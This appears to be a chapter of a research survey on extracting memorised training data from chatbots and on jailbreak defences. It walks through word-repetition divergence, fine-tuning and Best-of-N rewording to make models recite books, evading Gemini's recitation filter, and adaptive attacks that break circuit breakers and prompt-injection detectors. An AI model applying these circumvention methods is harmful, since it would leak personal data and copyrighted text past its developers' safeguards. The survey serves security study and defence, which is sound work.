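The tests of open models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* recovered hundreds of thousands of memorized sequences. In 2023 the same researchers tried their method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, by asking it to continue random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token match with known web text, so by this test ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct,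 a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It did so several hundred times, then drifted into other text, which the researchers call "divergence". Much of the new text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from web pages. Divergence made ChatGPT produce training data about 150 times as often as the Wikipedia snippets did, or in roughly 3% of its output.

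For $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorized passages. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same budget. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and a bitcoin address, a random string that no model could guess.

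OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte dataset and searched it for passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched ChatGPT's output. To see how long a coincidental match could be, they compared the dataset with news articles written later and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. The automatic search missed a lot of copied text. It found 70 of 494 outputs, while the researchers found 150 of them on the web by searching Google by hand.

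The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal data (email and postal addresses, phone numbers, social media handles, names and birthdays) and checked what they found against the web dataset. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorized personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% actually did. Nasr and colleagues later reported a lower figure than 16.9%, 9.5%, but it covers only phone numbers and email addresses. Both of these figures describe text that ChatGPT wrote after it had drifted, so neither is a rate for ordinary conversations. The attacker also couldn't choose whose details would appear.

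### Why repetition worked

ChatGPT stopped repeating a word and drifted into other text only when the word was a single token. With multi-token words, it either kept repeating or replied that the task would not be productive. Among single-token words, "company" produced training data 164 times as often as "know".

The researchers could measure the effect more closely in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because OpenAI's interface reported that model's probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

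Developers prepare pretraining data by joining many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. OpenAI does not let customers type this marker, but the researchers propose that a long run of one token may have much the same effect. In the open model LLaMA 7B, they found that repeating a token made part of the model's internal state increasingly similar to its state at the marker that opens a document. A chatbot reset in this way would stop answering the user and write web text as a base model does.

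This plausibly explains why ChatGPT stopped repeating, but not why it had memorized so much text. LLaMA 7B also stopped repeating, but it did not produce training data. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which is known to increase memorization, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that chat training had hidden memorized text without removing it. They gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages it had produced, each without its last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT had written every one of these passages during the attack, so they were certainly in its weights, yet a standard memorization test would have missed nearly all of them.

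However, that training included more than refusals. Repeating a word is a harmless request, and ChatGPT did not treat it as an attempt to get training data. The attack therefore shows that chat training as a whole can fail on an unusual input, but it provides little evidence of how reliably ChatGPT refused open requests for memorized text.

### An exploit and a vulnerability

The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published it 90 days later. It has since been patched, which was not hard, because a developer can filter out prompts that repeat a word many times or train the model to decline such requests.

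In computer security, an exploit is a particular attack, and a vulnerability is the flaw that makes the attack possible. If a website runs whatever commands visitors type, blocking every message that contains a command to delete its database won't protect it, because someone will find another way to write the command. The researchers argue that the word-repetition prompt was an exploit in this sense. Blocking repeated words does not fix ChatGPT's two underlying vulnerabilities, which were that it had memorized a great deal of text and that unusual inputs could make it stop responding as a chatbot.

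The distinction is useful for reading news of a "fixed" jailbreak, but it doesn't mean another equally strong exploit must exist. ChatGPT in 2023 was unusually vulnerable to this one, which did not carry over even to GPT-4. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on 12 open models, all of them drifted, but almost never into training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the text it then wrote was memorized. That test cost $113 and recovered passages from 23 documents.

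### Fine-tuning a chatbot to continue text

Nasr and colleagues also found an extraction method that worked on more models. If chat training stops a model from continuing text, a customer can use the company's fine-tuning service to teach it to continue text again. They prepared 1,000 examples in which the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the reply was the whole document. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4, to which OpenAI had given them special access.

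One set of examples came from the public collection The Pile. The other consisted of passages that the word-repetition attack had extracted from ChatGPT. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 new snippets from Wikipedia and counted the replies with at least one 50-token match to the web dataset, leaving out anything that was in the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of such replies in percent:

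| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on The Pile | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 10.23 | 23.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 11.49 | 20.46 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.71 |

The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 9.64%, well above the best result for its fine-tuned chat version. Fine-tuning therefore did not restore everything the base model could produce.

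The fine-tuned models also let an attacker target a chosen document, which the word-repetition attack did not. Given the beginning of a passage that ChatGPT was known to have memorized, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases. For excerpts from published books, the rate was 4%. That is a minimum for memorized books, since some of the books may not have been in the training data. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles. Personal data was rarer than in the word-repetition attack, with only four phone numbers or email addresses in the replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

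Others have looked for different training examples with the same effect. *Retracing the Past* (2025) fine-tunes a chat model on questions paired with wrong answers, without the usual conversational format, to weaken its chat training before extraction.

These results are better evidence that the model's weights store training text, because the fine-tuning data did not contain the extracted text. They do not show what an ordinary customer could get from ChatGPT, because the public does not use the fine-tuned model. This weakness is also harder to patch than the one the word-repetition prompt exploited, because teaching a model to complete documents is a normal use of a fine-tuning service.

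### Whole books from four chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get entire books from commercial models without fine-tuning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025, through the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers. The procedure had two phases:

1. Give the model part of the book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and ask it to continue word for word. This succeeds if a single unbroken run of correct words covers at least 60% of the part the researchers held back. If the model refuses, retry with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the instruction (the Best-of-N method).
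2. Ask the model over and over to continue, without giving it any more of the book. Stop when it refuses, writes something like "THE END" or reaches a limit on the number of requests.

Long outputs are rarely perfect, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates small errors without counting coincidences. They called it near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of those words that the output reproduces in long, almost exact spans, in the right order. To find the spans, a program identifies every run of words that matches the book exactly. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining spans across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words.

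If a model reproduces 60 words, gets the next four wrong and then reproduces another 70, the program joins the two runs and counts 130 words. If the model reproduces only the run of 70, the program counts nothing. The measure therefore understates extraction, but a high score is very hard to explain without memorization.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered prompts needed in phase 1 | Near-verbatim recall | Longest span, in words | Cost of phase 2 |
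|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, with recall of at least 94% for each. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. Across the 13 books in the study, though, most experiments had recall of 10% or less. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was still about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 was about 3,700.

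As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models got through phase 1. Extraction also failed on all four models for one older book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, so age alone does not make a book extractable.

The researchers warn against using these numbers to rank the models. They chose the settings that produced the most text for each model, and they mostly report a single run per book. They also picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so the study can test whether extraction is possible, but its results are a poor estimate of how much of an average book a chatbot could reproduce.

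A low recall score can have several causes. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it invented its own version of the scene, with the right characters and similar events but different sentences, and its recall was zero. With *Harry Potter*, it reproduced much of the first chapter and then refused to go on. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, restarting the procedure with the first sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals. This recovered more text from several books. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one, so its refusal at the end of chapter one did not mean it had run out of memorized text.

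Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the attack on September 9, 2025. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November, but the attack still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day waiting period ended on December 9. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the results can't be generalized to them.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

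In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In one set of tests, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

They divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize every excerpt. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 passages from each summary. The main score, which the paper calls book memorization coverage, pools all of these passages:

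coverage = (words of the book inside at least one match of five or more words) / (words in the book)

To avoid counting phrases the model had been given, the researchers removed any run of five words that also appeared in the summary. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 passages, or about 100 times as much text as the book.

Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT attack and the study of whole books, published a detailed criticism in September 2026, partly because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure. Cooper objected to the five-word matches, the possible leaks of wording through the summaries and the lack of a control with newer books. Pooling makes the short matches even less reliable, because a common phrase that appears just once in the many passages is counted everywhere it occurs in the book.

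*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also fine-tuned the models on computer-written stories instead of real novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The conference abstract describes the result of such training as "near-zero extraction". But Cooper points out that GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, while its longest exact match stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% coverage counts as near-zero extraction in this experiment, a similar score in another can't mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

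Cooper also complained that the paper did not report the lengths of its matches. Another version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does report them. The table shows how much of the covered text came from matches of each length, averaged over the three models:

| Length of match | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
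| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| **Average coverage of a book** | 48.5% | 35.2% |

Cooper's main objection holds up well against these figures. With the Murakami models, matches covered an average of 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of that coverage, or about 3% of the book, came from matches of at least 50 words. Most of the rest came from matches of fewer than ten words. But with GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered much more of some books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Neither chance nor wording leaked through a summary can plausibly explain that much exact text.

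The same version includes controls that compare the test books with unrelated books and with passages generated for them. According to the paper, chance matches fall well below its main results, which partly addresses the concern about coincidence. The controls do not settle whether the summaries leak the books' wording, because a summary of one book is unlikely to leak the wording of another. To test for leakage, the researchers would need to summarize new books and run the whole procedure on them, as Cooper suggests.

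Two other findings help show where the text came from. The fine-tuned models often wrote text from a different part of the book than the one in the summary, and 23 different summaries of *Midnight's Children* produced the same excerpt. When such a match is long, the summary can't have supplied the words. The researchers also searched two large collections of web text for the matches, and 90% of those longer than 150 words did not appear in either. This suggests that the models had learned from complete copies of the books rather than from quotations on websites. The strong similarity across the three models in which books are extractable is less informative, since all three received summaries of the same excerpts and could have benefited from the same leaks.

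Cooper does not dispute the longest matches, which run to about 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no exact match longer than 26 words for any of the 81 test books. This contrast does not depend on the disputed score, and it is good evidence that fine-tuning made the chatbot produce text it would otherwise have withheld.

The dispute matters more for the claim that a fine-tuned chatbot could replace a bought copy. A user must already have the book to write the summaries, and would need it again to pick out the matching fragments and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o for all 81 books cost at least $11,500. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output was much closer to a usable copy, because it came in order and the user had to supply only the opening.

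### Why filters for exact copies miss near copies

A company that doesn't want to rely on refusals can check the finished reply. The simplest output filter keeps an index of protected texts and blocks any reply that shares a long enough run of words with one of them. This check doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request, or on whether a jailbreak or fine-tuning has changed the model's behavior.

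This filter is weak because a single changed word ends a matching run. Suppose it blocks matches of 50 words or more, and the model gets every 40th word wrong. The longest run is then 39 words, so the filter blocks nothing, even though 97.5% of the words are correct.

Models make such changes without being asked. Grok 3 reproduced long stretches of a passage from *The Catcher in the Rye* exactly, but wrote "kick" where J. D. Salinger wrote "bang". Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a passage of *Frankenstein* with 141 matching words, but small differences split them into six exact runs, all shorter than 100 words. Ahmed and colleagues had to join nearby runs to measure extraction properly, and a filter would have to do something similar to detect this copying.

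Lowering the threshold catches more near copies but also blocks more harmless text, because legal notices, song titles, proverbs and famous quotations all produce short matches. A filter that allows for gaps avoids some of these mistaken blocks but requires more computation for every reply. Neither kind of filter can block a text that is missing from its index, and a phone number is too short for the method to work.

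Splitting a text across many replies is also a problem because a filter that checks each reply separately never checks the whole text. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, reply length affected whether a model's safeguards stopped a reply, and the researchers adjusted the length for every model. A company could instead add up the matches over a conversation or an account. A customer who asks for the next page of the same novel 480 times, as the researchers did with Claude, should be easy to detect.

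Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model in these studies with a visible filter against copying. After a number of requests, Google's interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. The researchers got around this by changing the model's settings and rewording their requests, and recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, however, attributes some of Gemini's lower scores to output filters, which evidently kept working after fine-tuning changed the model.

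### When there was no refusal to defeat

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did what the researchers asked, so the pages extracted from them are not necessarily failures of refusal training. Gemini never refused in phase 1, and Grok refused only once in the whole study, on the 24th request to continue *1984*. The results show that both models had memorized the books and that their training did not make them decline this kind of request, but they do not measure how well a refusal would have held up.

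Claude 3.7 Sonnet did refuse at first, so its result is a failure of a model-level safeguard. Random changes to the instruction got past the refusal, and Claude then continued *Harry Potter* through hundreds of plain requests without refusing again. This resembles the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues found in smaller models, but nobody has examined Claude's internals to see whether the cause is the same.

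GPT-4.1 came closest to showing what refusal training can do. The researchers needed thousands of altered prompts to get it to start reciting the book, and in every run it later refused to continue. These obstacles may lead someone who wants a free copy of a novel to buy it instead. They offer less protection for a short secret, such as a home address, which a model could reveal in a single reply before its next refusal.

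## Stronger refusals, unlearning and filtered training data

Most of the models in these experiments learned to refuse through ordinary instruction tuning and preference learning, and their refusals may have failed because this training was weak. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, complied with 57.8% of plainly harmful requests in one test without any jailbreak. Researchers have since tried several stronger kinds of training, and the early results were often impressive.

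### Training against attacks

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training. An algorithm searches for text that makes the current model comply with a harmful request, and the developer then trains the model to refuse that version. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [max over a of L(θ, request + a)]

Here a is the attack text, and the loss L is high when the model complies. The method takes a lot of compute because it has to repeat the search as the weights change.

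R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B whose developers trained it against GCG suffixes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared it with ordinary Mistral and with their own method. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation:

| Test | Ordinary Mistral | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
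|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| Conversation score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2's adversarial training worked well against GCG but barely helped against PAIR, whose readable prompts are very different from GCG's suffixes. The model's conversation score also fell by about a fifth, though other differences between its post-training and ordinary Mistral's may explain some of that loss.

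### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target the internal states that accompany harmful output, so in principle they work regardless of which prompt led to those states. Zou and colleagues trained on two sets of text: harmful answers without the requests, so that the model's existing refusals would not interfere, and a second set made up mainly of ordinary conversations.

A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. If h is its activation on a piece of text and h′ is the activation of the model in training, the losses are

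harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)

ordinary text: |h − h′|

Minimizing the harmful-text loss makes the model's activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones, while the ordinary-text loss preserves its other behavior. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and ends with equal weight on both. A harmful answer should then break down partway through, even if a jailbreak gets the model to start it.

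With Llama 3 8B, the average success rate over the ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model lost less than 1% on standard tests of ability, but it refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. The protection was strongest for kinds of harm that resembled the training examples.

### Refusing in the middle of an answer

Because ordinary refusal training mainly affects a reply's opening words, Qi and colleagues also trained the model on examples in which the reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. After this training, Llama 2 7B continued a harmful answer less than 5% of the time when given 40 tokens of it, down from 57%.

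Other defenses have worked less well. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that the same kind of attack on Qwen 3 8B still succeeded 44.5% of the time with its method, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% with competing methods.

### Reasoning about written rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from examples and ratings. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the rules themselves:

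1. Train the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and have the model reason about a request and answer it.
3. Remove the rules from the saved examples but keep the reasoning, then fine-tune the model on them. It learns to recall the rules without being shown them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which another model that can read the rules scores the answers.

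In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the rule the request breaks and refuses. This could reduce mismatched generalization, since the model turns an unfamiliar input into a familiar one before responding.

On a set of difficult harmful requests, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 gave safe replies 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous (94%, compared with 92.4%). The smaller o3-mini, which had the same kind of training, scored 0.73, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o, on a version of StrongREJECT that measures safety against only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each request.

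These models differ from GPT-4o in much more than their safety training. *STAIR* (2025) gives a closer comparison, between open reasoning models and the same models trained with deliberative alignment. On plain harmful requests, the safety score of a small DeepSeek model rose from 0.56 to 0.98, and OpenO1's rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Under PAIR, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.30 to 0.58, but OpenO1's rose only from 0.34 to 0.38. Both models' mathematics scores fell by less than one percentage point.

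The difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o was much smaller when people could invent new attacks than when the models were tested on published jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) found that in a public contest in January 2025, the average participant's success rate was 3.6% against a nearly final version of o3-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defense it targets. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations reported such attacks on 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025).

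Their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the most promising prompts to improve the next proposals. In one version, a language model writes the prompts and reinforcement learning updates its weights. Another keeps a population of prompts and has a language model produce variations on the best ones. The researchers also ran gradient-based attacks and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

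Only two of the 12 defenses were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The table gives the automated attacks' success rates:

| Defense | How it works | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
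| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains against examples of injection | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains against examples of injection | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Injection | Over 90% each |
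| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Injection | Over 80%* |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares actions | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

*Accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the real one.

Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. In a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one human participant succeeded in each. This doesn't mean that a typical person would do better than the automated search.

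About a month after Circuit Breakers was published, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against it by changing a few details of an attack that Zou and colleagues had used themselves. That attack adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so only someone with the weights can use it, and Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts. Nasr and colleagues' later attack on Circuit Breakers used ordinary text prompts.

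Their study is strong evidence that the original tests were misleading, but weaker evidence that the defenses are useless. The researchers deliberately allowed the attacks a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each defense adds for an attacker. A defense that made jailbreaks take a hundred times more work could still count as broken. Some of the attacks also used a detector's confidence scores, which a real service might not reveal. Deliberative alignment was not among the 12 defenses tested.

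### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test consists of prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers often train against the same prompts or similar ones, so a high score may show only that the model has learned to recognize them. A real attacker can try new prompts when the old ones fail, so the failure rate on a list of old prompts is weak evidence of how the model would respond to the best prompt an attacker could find.

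Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that three well-known role-play jailbreaks almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and did worse than sending the harmful request plainly. This is probably because the companies had trained against such roles. Yet an attack that disguised the request in another format succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. This attack was allowed 36 queries per request and the role-play prompts five, but plain requests with 36 queries succeeded only 8% of the time with GPT-4o and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.

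Running a well-known algorithm such as GCG is not necessarily an adaptive test either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that a new kind of safety training for a model with 7 billion weights stopped an average of 97.7% of attacks by PAIR, GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR that searches through a tree of prompts. The model had not seen these attacks in training, so the result is more informative than a test on familiar prompts, but none of the three attacks was designed to defeat this defense.

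A test run under only one set of conditions can also mislead. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each jailbreak the same and changed only the system prompt, which described ordinary personality traits. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the prompt described a conscientious personality. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% with one of the descriptions. No trait was consistently safe or unsafe, so a developer can't fix the problem by choosing the right personality.

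### Has any defense held up since?

The best candidate so far is the jailbreak detector described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026). It looks for geometric patterns in a model's internal states. Its developers designed three adaptive versions of GCG to jailbreak Llama 2 and evade the detector at the same time. None succeeded more than 19% of the time, while adaptive attacks on earlier defenses succeeded 74% of the time on average.

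That is encouraging, but the developers may have overlooked the attack that would work best against their detector. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how attackers defeated several similar defenses by searching for prompts that produced a harmful answer while keeping the model's activations indistinguishable from those of a harmless conversation. No one outside the development team has yet published an attempt to break the new detector.

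Researchers are also testing defenses more strictly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the attacker is a language model trained separately against each target. It gets 40 attempts at each of 85 harmful requests, with access to its earlier attempts and their scores. Most defenses stay the same while attackers learn from every refusal, but the defense in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) learns from the attacks it encounters.

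Combining defenses also helps. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses and found that no single defense was always best, but some combinations greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. They used single-prompt attacks and did not redesign them for each combination. Nasr and colleagues got past combined detectors as well, but still recommend using detectors as one layer of defense because these stop less determined attackers.

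### Unlearning

If a model no longer has a piece of dangerous knowledge, a jailbreak cannot bring it out. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge after pretraining, much as concept erasure does for image generators. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations h′ on dangerous text move toward a random direction u:

loss = |h′ − αu|

The constant α is large, so the model's activations on this text end up far from any useful state. Researchers developed circuit breakers from this method and also use them for unlearning.

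Such training often disrupts a model's use of knowledge without removing that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing methods. Human red-teamers have recovered biosecurity knowledge through conversation alone from models that had undergone unlearning. Some methods also damage unrelated abilities.

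A model that recovers missing knowledge after fine-tuning on examples that contain it may be relearning it. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using harmless data. They applied circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of certain biology, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the suppression quickly wore off. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialized virology that fast, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

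### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested the more thorough approach of keeping the material out of the training data. The researchers chose biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents containing at least two of these terms were flagged. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main pretraining data. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the final stage of pretraining and restored those it classified as harmless. This lowered the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train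 the model.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to retraining when the researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing subjects. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times the fine-tuning that earlier defenses could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored none of the missing knowledge, presumably because the models had never learned it.

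This does not make an open-weight model permanently safe. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, and an attacker who can afford that can probably run a longer one. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to produce, and material about real weapons would be harder to get.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. A model with web search could find such material by itself. Circuit breakers made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt defeated every model. (Someone who already has the right document also gains less from the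 model's help.)

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behavior. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs only a general understanding of language to be insulting or to attempt a harmful request, whereas it learns technical facts from a small number of documents.

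The knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help a vaccine researcher, so filtering it out may make the model less useful to the researcher. A company with a closed model could reduce this drawback by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material, but an open-weight developer can't control access this way. The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering works at the scale of today's leading models, which might be able to work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Several companies mention filtering their pretraining data, but at the time of the study none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

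### Limiting what a model stores about one person

Removing dangerous subjects from training data leaves most personal data in place, because it is scattered through ordinary text. Filters for personal data, such as OpenAI's, reduce the amount but don't remove all of it. OpenAI reported that o1 refused to reproduce training data in nearly all of its tests, but those tests don't measure what the model's weights contain.

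Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is effective and takes little compute. Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. But removing copies of a document doesn't remove an email address that appears in the signatures of 50 different messages.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

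Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one record can affect the finished model. In practice, the software limits how much each record can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee covers everything anyone could do with the model, so an attacker can't get around it with a prompt.

Google's VaultGemma, an open-weight model released in September 2025, has a billion weights and was pretrained this way from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained without a certain sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the phone number in it, training on that sequence could raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of training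 passages and found no sign that it had memorized the next 50.

Private training makes the model much less capable. Google compared VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise that hides the effect of individual records also makes learning less efficient, so private training needs far more data and computing power to reach the same quality.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when the same information appears in several sequences. For k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With five sequences, the factor is about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million chance could rise to about 2%, and with 50 the bound is useless. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more effective, but people whose details appear in many different documents remain less protected. Neither method protects a customer record that a company puts in its chatbot's prompt.

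## Red-teaming of deployed systems and their filters

A company that runs its own chatbot can back up the model's refusals with safety classifiers, account monitoring and bans. Academic researchers rarely test all these defenses together, and an attack success rate is a poor measure of how hard a real attacker would have to work. Red-teamers can measure this effort by attacking the service much as an outsider would and recording the hours, skill and money needed to break it. They include members of the public competing for a bounty, specialists brought in by the developer, and people who work for governments.

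Red-teamers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, because someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct, detailed answers, and an untrained person could not tell which answers were wrong.

### Training filters from written rules

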